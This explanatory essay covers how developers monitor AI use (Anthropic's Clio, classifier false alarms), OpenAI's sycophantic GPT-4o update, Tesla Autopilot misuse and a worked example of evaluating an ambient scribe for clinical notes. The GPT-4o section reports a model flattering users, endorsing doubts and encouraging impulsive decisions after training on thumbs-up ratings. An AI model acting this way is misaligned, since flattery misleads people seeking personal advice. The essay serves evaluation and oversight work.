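Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from one week in October 2024. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10%, and writing, research and education for 6–10% each. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams, running fantasy role-playing games and modelling traffic. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to concern care for elderly people.

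Clio also found coordinated abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Other clusters led to accounts generating sexual role-play or reselling access to Claude.

These practices were already against Anthropic's rules, so Clio's main contribution was to show who was involved and how they worked. After Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it also used Clio to look for unforeseen harms. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped improve safeguards, but they give no example of a harmful use that was new to Anthropic.

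For this safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final deletion of private descriptions. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Before copying the method, a developer should therefore decide who may see such results.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in other detectors. Anthropic compared the flags from its safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of the same conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

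Other researchers and companies have since studied chatbot use in education, the economy and health. The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside Clio as an example of monitoring that publishes only aggregated results.

Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort ChatGPT messages into a fixed list of topics. They found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share would amount to about 340 million messages a week.

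A fixed list makes it easy to follow a known use from month to month. It is less helpful for finding a new one, which will probably end up under "other" or in the nearest existing category. A developer could use clusters to find new uses, then add them to a fixed list to track their growth.

### How large a sample to take

If a use makes up a share *p* of conversations, a random sample needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. A use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore requires a sample of about 300,000. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing 300,000 at that rate would cost about $146.

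But one conversation isn't enough to form a cluster. The table shows how many conversations would have to be sampled if the software discarded clusters of fewer than 50. It assumes that every example of the use ends up in the same cluster and that the cost rises in proportion to the sample size.

| Illustration: how common the use is | Sample for a 95% chance of one example | Sample for a 95% chance of 50 examples | Cost of the larger sample |
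|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 62,000 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 620,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6.2 million | $3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 62 million | $30,000 |

A large chatbot company has enough conversations for any of these samples, but the maker of a smaller product may not. Suppose customers use the meeting assistant for three million meetings a year, and in 30 of those cases employers search secret recordings for union organisers. At that rate of one in 100,000, even a full year's records would fall short of the 50 examples needed for a cluster. A developer worried about that use would have to look for it directly.

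### Why most alarms are false

A developer that knows what it is looking for can train a detector to flag it. Suppose a harmful use occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. Out of a million conversations:

- 100 involve the harmful use, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 don't, and the detector flags about 1,000 of them.

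Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, so staff would have to review about 12 flagged conversations to find one real case. Automatically banning every flagged user would punish mostly innocent people. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action against accounts based solely on Clio's clusters.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to how common the use is. A developer can correct for false alarms, but small errors in the correction can greatly distort the estimate. If the developer assumes that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations when the true figure is 0.11%, it will estimate that the use is about twice as common as it is.

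Searching a smaller, more relevant set of conversations helps. If one in 100 conversations in that set involves the harmful use, about 90% of the conversations the same detector flags would be real cases. Anthropic did something similar before the 2024 US elections, when it had Claude select conversations about American politics and then ran Clio on those. But the analysis can't find cases that the first selection leaves out.

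A second detector can also remove false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag a fantasy character's weapons as a real threat, the false alarm will remain.

### Personal advice and an agreeable chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them and could also endorse their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

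OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The company tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and in-house experts talked to it. Safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Finally, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

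None of the tests required before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other test results looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked it.

The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have helped cause the problem. During training, the company had added a reward based on these ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in the test.

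OpenAI admitted that it was only now fully recognising how many people used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". This use had been less common even a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of the company's work. Flattery is mostly annoying when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, but it matters much more when they are deciding whether to leave their family.

An intended purpose can be broad enough to cover a use that the developer has hardly tested. Personal advice, for example, was not clearly outside ChatGPT's intended purpose. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that it wanted ChatGPT to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Many of the about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week would reasonably take that to include decisions about their private lives.

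OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if A/B test results were good. It said it would give more weight to testers' judgement and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. It also made personal advice a larger part of its safety work. In October 2025, it announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

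The update was still causing concern that summer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's public statements on sycophancy with its actions, after a news article about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling".

If OpenAI had regularly compared its tests with how people were using ChatGPT, it might have noticed this gap sooner. But even an accurate count of requests for personal advice would not have shown whether the advice was good.

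### Drivers who stopped paying attention

Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed, keeps it a safe distance from other cars, and keeps it in its lane. Tesla intended it for drivers who supervise it constantly. The cars checked for hands on the steering wheel, but some drivers found this check easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already closed one investigation, into a crash with a truck, without seeking a recall.

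NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. The agency widened it the following year to examine whether Autopilot itself made drivers less effective at supervising the car, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*.

In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), its closing report, the agency described its review of 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

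- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". The agency attributed the problem to the design as well as to careless driving, because the design made it easy for drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Autopilot also worked in slippery conditions, against Tesla's recommendations, and a warning had not kept drivers to the intended uses.

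In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars for a software update that strengthened the warnings to drivers. AutoInformed reports that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. But Tesla wrote in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 98.6% of the cars had received the remedy by July 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether the remedy worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, after further crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

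The case shows that records can establish foreseeable misuse without showing how common it is. NHTSA collected records of crashes, not a random sample of journeys, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often drivers stopped paying attention or how much each lapse raised the risk. Those estimates would also require records of journeys without crashes.

Crash reports also come only after people have been hurt. A developer could look for earlier signs, such as drivers repeatedly ignoring warnings. For the meeting assistant, a similar sign would be managers approving a long summary within a few seconds.

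### Uses the records don't show

A conversation may look innocent because the harm happens outside it, as with phishing emails. When a manager puts an unchecked summary in an employee's disciplinary file, the assistant's records may show only her request for a summary. Even when a request looks suspicious, the developer may not know why the person made it. A question about hiding a camera, for example, could come from a novelist or a stalker.

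People can also split harmful work into several requests. An employer could ask one system to transcribe secret recordings, another to collect each worker's remarks and a third to sort those remarks by subject. Each request would look like office work, and no developer would see the whole plan. Clio found the spam network because the network's accounts made similar requests to the same company, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not detect misuse divided among different models. Clio also can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

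Other harms are visible only across many cases. If an assistant slightly underrates women's CVs, no single ranking will prove it. An evaluator has to compare thousands of rankings, preferably of CVs that differ only in whether they suggest a man or a woman. Rao and colleagues write that incident reporting may also miss a harm spread across thousands of people, because nobody can see it in an individual case.

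NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is the most useful survey of these problems. NIST published it in March 2026, after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It records what specialists think is missing but doesn't measure how often each gap leads to harm.

Developers often don't receive the records they need to find unintended uses. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may know how customers use the product but have no reason to tell the model's developer. Privacy law and contracts can also prevent the company from sharing conversations. Employees may use personal accounts for work, leaving their employer with no record.

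The problem is worse for open-weight models. OpenAI does not see what someone asks a private copy of gpt-oss, and it would not know if a clinic were using a downloaded copy of Whisper. One workshop participant said such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers can still look at published modified versions, user discussions and incident reports, but these over-represent uses that people are willing to talk about or that make the news.

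Even developers that have the records don't always use them. Some workshop participants said many organisations fail to monitor violations of their terms of service. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring and the lack of incentive to report the findings. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but one participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

Records of use therefore work best alongside direct observation. Schwartz and colleagues suggest using red-teaming to find failures and field tests to learn how often they occur in regular use. The developer could ask a group of customers to show where they sent their last 20 meeting summaries and to say whether anyone checked them. It should also ask employees named in the summaries, who may know about a disciplinary file that their manager doesn't mention.

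## Testing a system you already have for a new application

Suppose a surgery with six doctors pays for the meeting assistant to summarise its staff meetings. One doctor starts running it during consultations and pasting the summaries into her patients' records, and her colleagues want to do the same. The developer tested the assistant only on business meetings, so the surgery has to find out for itself whether the summaries are good enough. The steps it takes would suit anyone who wants to use a system they already have for work its developer didn't test it on. All the surgery's figures are invented.

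### Describe the use and the cost of its errors

"Clinical notes" is too vague a description to test, because it could cover notes from home visits and telephone calls, or dictated letters. A better description would be: "In face-to-face consultations in English with adults, the assistant listens through a laptop on the desk and drafts a note. The doctor corrects the draft and saves it before she calls the next patient."

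The surgery should also write down who depends on the result. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from a Singapore government agency, notes that an application can affect people who don't use it. In this case, the patient bears most of the risk even though the doctor uses the assistant.

| Illustration: error in the draft | What it could cost | Who might catch it |
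|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an allergy to penicillin | a dangerous prescription months later | the doctor, while she remembers the visit |
| Adds a medicine the patient doesn't take | the wrong treatment | the doctor or a pharmacist |
| Gives the patient her sister's symptoms | unnecessary tests | the doctor |
| Misspells the patient's employer | a few seconds to correct | anyone |

Omissions deserve particular attention because a later reader can't see what is missing. The surgery counts an omission as serious if it could change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

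When testing a system, owners often forget to include the people who will check its output. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) recommend studying how people interact with a system as well as what it can do. At the surgery, a doctor will have about a minute to read each of the assistant's drafts, so the surgery has to test the doctor's checking as well as the assistant.

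The description should also exclude advice, because a summarising tool can give it without being asked. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, reports that one draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history.

### Check the licence and the legal duties

Checking the assistant's terms comes early because it takes little effort and may rule out the use altogether. The terms forbid recording children, so the surgery can test the assistant only on adults unless the developer agrees otherwise in writing.

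NHS bodies in England have further duties when they adopt an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to assign a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, and assess the effects on data protection. They must also make sure that the supplier has done its own clinical safety work and that the product connects to their patient records. A company that built its assistant for business meetings has probably not done the safety work or built the connection, and the surgery can't fix that by testing. An NHS surgery may well do better to buy a product made for consultations. The rest of this example assumes that the developer agrees to do the missing work.

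These duties still apply if the project is called a pilot. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, but not as a way to avoid compliance.

The surgery also needs to know whether the assistant is a medical device. Under guidance from the UK's medical regulator, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool isn't a medical device if its maker intends it only to summarise consultations for a clinician to review, but an identical tool is one if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Using software in a clinic doesn't by itself make it a device, so the meeting assistant probably isn't one. In the EU, a high-risk new use could also give the owner the developer's duties under Article 25.

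The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summarising tool judges what matters, so similar tools may face different rules because of their marketing. The college also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for mistakes. I find the first point persuasive, since choosing what to leave out of a medical note is a clinical judgement. Whoever is right, an owner can't infer from "not a medical device" that anyone has tested the product. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, reminds NHS organisations that they remain responsible for deploying such products safely.

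Patients must know about the recording too. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), NHS organisations don't need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but they must be open about it. A test whose output nobody uses may not count as part of the patient's care, so the surgery should take advice before assuming the same rule applies.

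### Ask which evidence carries over

Each use needs its own evidence of validity, but some of the developer's results may still help. For each result, the surgery can ask how the conditions of the developer's test differ from those in the consulting room.

| Illustration: the developer's result | What has changed | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of words wrong in English business meetings | the speakers, the room and the vocabulary | no, measure it again |
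| Summaries assign tasks to the right people | a medical note is more than a list of tasks | hardly at all |
| Nobody can hide the recording notice | the notice is on a screen the patient can't see | no, the surgery needs another notice |
| Outsiders could not get into stored transcripts | the transcripts now contain health data | partly, if the storage is the same |

A common mistake is to rely on a benchmark score instead, such as the language model's score on medical exam questions. Singapore AISI warns that a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee a system is fit for deployment, because the model may fail when it has to handle an organisation's own data, filters and long conversations. Exam questions also contain all the facts the model needs, whereas a patient may not mention the most important one until she is leaving.

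Missing inputs can make a model useless for a new application, even when the task sounds the same. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of models that rely on medical test results. Such a model may work well after a doctor has suspected an illness and ordered tests, but its owner can't simply use it earlier, before those results exist.

Studies of other scribes are most useful for deciding what to look for. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that all of them left something out. The cardiology clinic's scribe, working in Dutch, turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that no human note-taker would make. The surgery should therefore check for omissions and incorrect medicine names.

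These studies are less useful for predicting how well the assistant will do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compared AI notes with those of human scribes over 710 emergency visits and found the AI notes about as good for adults but worse for children. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different language models produced different notes from the same instructions, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Some settings have no studies to draw on. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry, found no studies of AI-written clinical notes or letters there.

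### Build the test set from the new setting

The surgery should list every consultation over six weeks that fits its description and choose the test visits at random, including late appointments and patients who bring a talkative relative. Consultations from doctors who volunteer are easier to collect but less reliable, because those doctors are probably keen on the assistant and may choose quiet rooms and patients who speak clearly. The surgery can add some difficult cases, such as a visit about five similar-sounding medicines, but should report them separately because they would distort the overall rate.

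It also needs a second, smaller set of about 60 visits for development. Doctors will want to adjust the assistant's instructions, perhaps by telling it always to list allergies. If they look at the errors in the test set, change the instructions and run the same visits again, the score will rise partly because the instructions now fit those visits. They can experiment freely on the development set, but must finalize the instructions before anyone sees a result from the main test.

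Someone then has to decide what counts as an error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The surgery could use a similar scale. The people marking the drafts should compare each one with the recording, because the doctor's own note may leave out the same facts as the draft.

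The result can depend heavily on what is counted. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors in 2,160 data points (such as the name or strength of a medicine), or about 2%. At that rate, if each consultation contained 20 such points and errors occurred independently, about a third of consultations would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^20). Since the surgery cares about patients, it counts visits with at least one serious omission.

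If marking a visit takes 15 minutes, 600 visits will take 150 hours. A second clinician could mark 100 of them independently, which adds 25 hours and shows how often the two agree. Language models can mark drafts much faster, but IMDA recommends that they supplement experts rather than replace them. Simple automatic scores can also mislead, because a summary that copied the whole transcript would be perfectly accurate and complete. IMDA therefore suggests measuring the length of summaries too.

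### Choose a baseline

The most useful comparison is usually with current practice, which for the surgery means its doctors' own notes. Almost any draft would look good compared with no note at all, and a perfect note would be an unfair standard because existing records have gaps too. The intensive-care study describes missing data as particularly common in them.

The markers should apply the same definition of a serious omission to the doctors' notes from the same visits, preferably without knowing who or what wrote each one. Doctors may write more carefully when they know someone will check, so the baseline could be slightly better than their usual notes.

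The baseline should also include time. In the emergency study, physicians added more text to their notes with AI than with human scribes, and spent longer on them. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality. The surgery therefore has to time its own doctors, including the time they spend correcting drafts.

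### Fix the pass mark before testing

As in dual-use testing, the owner should set the pass mark before seeing any scores. IMDA recommends recording the reasons for any later change. It distinguishes absolute limits, which apply to unacceptable failures, from pass marks set by comparison with human performance, similar products or an earlier version of the system.

The surgery sets a limit of 5% for visits in which the draft has a serious omission. That would be far too high if notes went straight into the record, but the doctor reads every draft first. The surgery also decides to stop the test after a single invented medicine until someone has found the cause, and to require that checking a draft take less time than writing a note.

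The limit applies to the true rate over all such visits, which a sample can only estimate. Suppose the markers find serious omissions in 9 of 300 visits, or 3%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of visits and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

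For 9 omissions in 300 visits, the interval is (0.0364 ± 0.0203) / 1.0128, or about 1.6% to 5.6%. The upper end is above the 5% limit, so the test has not shown that the assistant meets it. With 18 omissions in 600 visits, which is the same rate, the interval is about 1.9% to 4.7%, and the assistant passes.

An owner can use the same formula to choose the sample size. The table shows how often an assistant with a true rate of 3% would pass if passing requires the whole interval to lie below 5%.

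| Illustration: visits in the test | Most omissions allowed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 32% |
| 600 | 19 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 88% |

Even with 600 visits, the surgery would wrongly turn down a good enough assistant about one time in three. It should choose the number of visits beforehand and keep to it. If it adds 300 more visits after an assistant fails on the first 300, an assistant that really breaches the limit gets a second chance to pass by luck.

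IMDA's guide suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common problems, but even with a perfect score on 50 cases, the confidence interval for the failure rate reaches 7.1%. The guide also underestimates how many prompts are needed to find rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 for detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but the correct figure is about 92,000. Testing with 10,000 prompts would produce at least one failure only about 63% of the time.

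The assistant can pass the limit without being better than the doctors. Suppose the doctors' own notes had serious omissions in 24 of the 600 visits, against 18 for the assistant. Both left out something serious in six visits, only the assistant did in 12, and only the doctor did in 18. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 18 would occur more than a third of the time. The surgery can say that the drafts met its limit, and that it couldn't tell whether they were better or worse than its doctors' notes.

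### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for chance in choosing the visits, not for the kinds of patient missing from the sample. The surgery left out children because of the licence, and patients who refused to be recorded were also missing. If the patients who refused had more sensitive problems, the omission rate for their visits could be quite different.

The overall omission rate can also be acceptable when the rate for one group is not. Suppose 60 of the 600 patients spoke English as a second language, and seven of the 18 omissions were in their notes. Their omission rate would be 11.7%, with an interval of 5.8% to 22%, compared with 2% for the other 540 patients. The assistant would pass overall but exceed the limit for these 60. NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for people who speak English as a second language or have some accents or speech disorders,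 so the surgery should decide before the test to report results for these groups separately.

Visits to the same doctor also tend to resemble one another. If 600 visits come from six doctors, 100 each, even a correlation of 0.01 between visits to the same doctor makes the sample only as precise as one of about 300 independent visits (600 / (1 + 99 × 0.01)). The interval around 3% would again reach about 5.6%, and the assistant would no longer pass. The surgery could reduce the problem by recruiting more doctors from neighbouring surgeries and using fewer visits from each.

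The markers may miss some omissions. If they found only three-quarters of them, the 18 they found would mean there were actually 24, and the upper end of the interval would rise to 5.9%. Having a second clinician mark some of the visits gives a rough idea of how many omissions the markers miss.

### Run the system without using its output

The surgery can collect its 600 drafts through a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, defines this as running an unchanging system on live clinical data while hiding its predictions from clinicians, so they can't affect anyone's care. The doctors write their notes as usual, and only the markers see the assistant's drafts.

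A silent trial reveals problems that stored recordings can't, such as a laptop that loses its connection or a draft that arrives after the patient has left. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a silent trial also exposes a language model to unexpected kinds of request. The surgery should count visits for which no draft appeared, because leaving them out would limit the evaluation to visits where the technology worked.

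Some hospitals use a variation in which clinicians see the output only after making their own decisions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital made their decisions about patients before surgery, then put their questions to a chatbot and recorded whether it agreed with the senior physician's advice. This is cheaper than hiring markers, and the clinicians know the patient, but they may judge an answer leniently if it matches their own decision.

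A silent trial can't show how people will behave once they rely on the system. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built a silent mode into AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians from January to April 2025 and ran it silently for the others, to compare what each group did when the tool found a problem. Testing before deployment had not shown that many clinicians had slow computer systems, which delayed the advice. Penda discovered this by following clinicians at work.

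The biggest unknown for the surgery is how well its doctors check the drafts. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The surgery can test how well they check, without risk to patients, by staging consultations with actors and giving the doctors drafts with planted omissions. If they catch 28 of 40, or 70%, an omission rate of 3% in the drafts would fall to about 0.9% in the finished notes. Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones. In six of the 18 visits where the assistant left out something serious, the doctor's own note also had a serious omission, so she might not have noticed the gap in the draft.

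### Start small and keep checking

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a good silent trial is not enough to justify live use. Each new stage needs acceptance criteria written beforehand, a way to go back, and named people in charge, including someone who can switch the system off without calling a meeting. The surgery might begin with two doctors for a month, keep the old method available, and exclude patients with English as a second language until the assistant does better for them.

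NHS England wants adopters to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. If the surgery marks 50 random drafts a month, it will soon notice a complete breakdown. But a rise in serious omissions from 3% to 6% would mean about three a month instead of one or two, which could easily be chance, so the surgery also needs to combine results over several months. It can track how much doctors change the drafts, although fewer changes may mean that the drafts have improved or that the doctors have stopped reading them. Repeating the test with planted omissions would help the surgery tell which.

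The developer may also replace the language model inside the assistant, and the 600 visits are then evidence about a product the surgery no longer has. IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a change to the model, instructions or connected systems. If the surgery has a legal basis for keeping the recordings, it can run them through the new version and check the drafts that have changed most first. NHS England advises organisations to secure contractual rights to deal with new risks when a supplier updates its model. Without advance notice of an update, the surgery might learn about it only when its doctors complain.

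### Choosing among many candidate uses

The surgery started with one idea, but a hospital or a large company may have dozens. Some will come from what staff already do with AI without permission. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), people from 27 organisations connected with critical infrastructure consistently described informal use of public AI tools as widespread. Staff are more likely to talk about such uses if the owner promises not to punish them. NHS England suggests mapping existing work to find places where a scribe could help, which may turn up tasks that nobody has tried to automate.

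Suppose a hospital has 20 candidate uses for the assistant. Testing each one fully would take 175 hours, or 3,500 hours in total. The hospital can reduce this by examining many uses briefly and only a few thoroughly.

| Illustration: stage | Uses examined | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on paper | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Trial on 20 cases | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Full test | 2 | 175 | 350 |
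| All stages | | | 470 |

The paper check rules out uses that the licence forbids, that would save little time, or whose errors nobody could catch. IMDA describes two ways to prioritise risks that would also work here. The owner can rate each risk on a published list, or start with what matters most to the owner and the people affected. The second way is often faster, but the owner may have to justify its choices later. An ability profile can also help by showing which tasks are probably too demanding for the model.

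The trial on 20 cases is much more useful for rejecting uses than for approving them. If the true rate of serious failures were 5%, four or more would occur in 20 cases less than 2% of the time, so the hospital can reasonably drop a use that does that badly. But a use with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, would have no serious failures in 20 cases about 12% of the time.

Choosing the best of many results can also make the assistant look better than it is. Suppose the hospital skips the paper check, tries all 20 uses on 50 cases each and counts how many outputs are good enough to use. Suppose also that the assistant's true success rate is 70% for each use. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 82% on average. If the pass mark is 80%, each use has only an 8% chance of passing, but there is about an 81% chance that at least one will. A manager who hears only about a use that passed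 will think the hospital has found something the assistant does unusually well.

The hospital can avoid this by using the first 50 cases only to choose a use, then testing that use on new cases and reporting the second score, which in this example will probably be close to 70%. The report should also give the number of uses the hospital tried, including those it abandoned. An owner who tries 20 sets of instructions on one use and reports the best score inflates the result in the same way, which is another reason for the surgery to experiment only on its 60 development visits.

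## What happened when systems were put to new uses

The surgery is invented, and few real owners have tested a new use so methodically. Biologists tried a protein model on new problems within days of getting it, hospitals used X-ray software made for adults on children, and the US military fell out with a supplier over whether the military could use the supplier's language model for any lawful purpose.

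### New jobs for a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict the shape of a single chain from its sequence. In a 2020 competition whose entrants did not know the answers, its predictions were about as accurate as structures biologists had worked out in the laboratory.

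Many proteins work in groups called complexes, which DeepMind had not designed AlphaFold to predict. Within days of the code's release in July 2021, users found a workaround. They joined the sequences of two proteins with a stretch of filler so that AlphaFold treated the pair as one long chain, and it often placed the two correctly against each other. In October, DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, which it had trained on complexes. In the company's own tests, the new version got the contact between two different proteins roughly right about 70% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the workaround.

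Users could check the idea quickly because biologists had already published the structures of thousands of complexes. The workaround succeeded 40% of the time, which showed an ability worth developing, but anyone who relied on it without checking would have been wrong more often than not.

Other biologists hoped that AlphaFold could predict the effects of mutations. Changing a single amino acid can make a protein less stable, so that it unfolds or stops working. A protein folds into its shape because that shape is stable, so it seemed sensible to expect AlphaFold to be less confident in its predicted shape when a mutation made the protein unstable. AlphaFold's developers warned that it "has not been validated for predicting the effect of mutations", but expectations were so high that Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations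 on protein stability*.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. One study tested whether the difference between the original and mutated protein's scores at the mutated position matched the measured change in stability. It used existing laboratory measurements for 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins.

The confidence score hardly tracked stability. The correlation was −0.17, where −1 would mean that confidence fell exactly in step with stability and 0 would mean no relationship, so the score accounted for only about 3% of the variation in stability. Average confidence across the whole protein had a correlation of just 0.02, and combining the two scores made little difference. A second test compared the change in confidence with the brightness of 796 mutants of a glowing jellyfish protein. The correlation was again weak, at 0.17.

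The correlation was much stronger, at −0.67, for a group of 29 mutations that replaced a small amino acid with a much larger one. But the researchers had divided the data in many ways, and one group of 29 can easily stand out by chance. Somebody would have to test the pattern on new mutations before relying on it.

AlphaFold probably failed because it relies heavily on comparisons with related proteins, and changing one amino acid among hundreds barely alters those comparisons. Its developers say they don't expect it to predict an unfolded shape for a protein with a destabilising mutation. An unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that a mutation is harmless.

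*Molecular characterization of antimalarial resistance and hrp2/3 deletions in Plasmodium falciparum strains* is a study of malaria parasites collected in Tanzania from 2021 to 2024. It describes AlphaFold's web server as able to predict how a single mutation affects a protein's structure, and reports that none of the mutations examined changed the structure of a protein linked to drug resistance. However, two programs built to predict stability rated four of the same mutations as destabilising. The researchers called for laboratory tests.

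Purpose-built programs do better than AlphaFold's confidence scores, but not by enough to settle such questions. According to Pak and colleagues, programs that work from a protein's structure reach correlations of at most 0.59 in independent tests, and using AlphaFold's structures instead of laboratory ones doesn't improve the result. *Accurate predictions of protein mutational effects* instead calculates the energy change from physics.

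Pak and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon train a model like AlphaFold to predict stability, because researchers had published only about 10,000 stability measurements, whereas AlphaFold had learned from about 150,000 structures. Google DeepMind avoided this shortage with AlphaMissense, released in September 2023, by adapting AlphaFold to predict whether a mutation causes disease instead. The developers trained it on which variants are common in humans and other primates, since a common variant is unlikely to be very harmful. AlphaMissense classified 89% of the 71 million possible single changes in human proteins as either probably harmless or probably disease-causing, and left the rest uncertain.

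A geneticist can use AlphaMissense to decide which of a patient's mutations to investigate first, but an engineer could not use it to find out whether a mutation makes an enzyme more resistant to heat. Even a model built to judge mutations therefore has to be tested again when it is used to answer a different question about them.

### Adult X-ray software on children

Most software for reading chest X-rays was trained on X-rays of adults. Children's chests look different, especially in babies, whose hearts take up more of the chest and whose thymus (a gland that later shrinks) can resemble a disease. Hospitals still have good reason to try the adult products on children because few companies make a pediatric version. Like a drug prescribed off-label, these products have at least passed tests for their original use.

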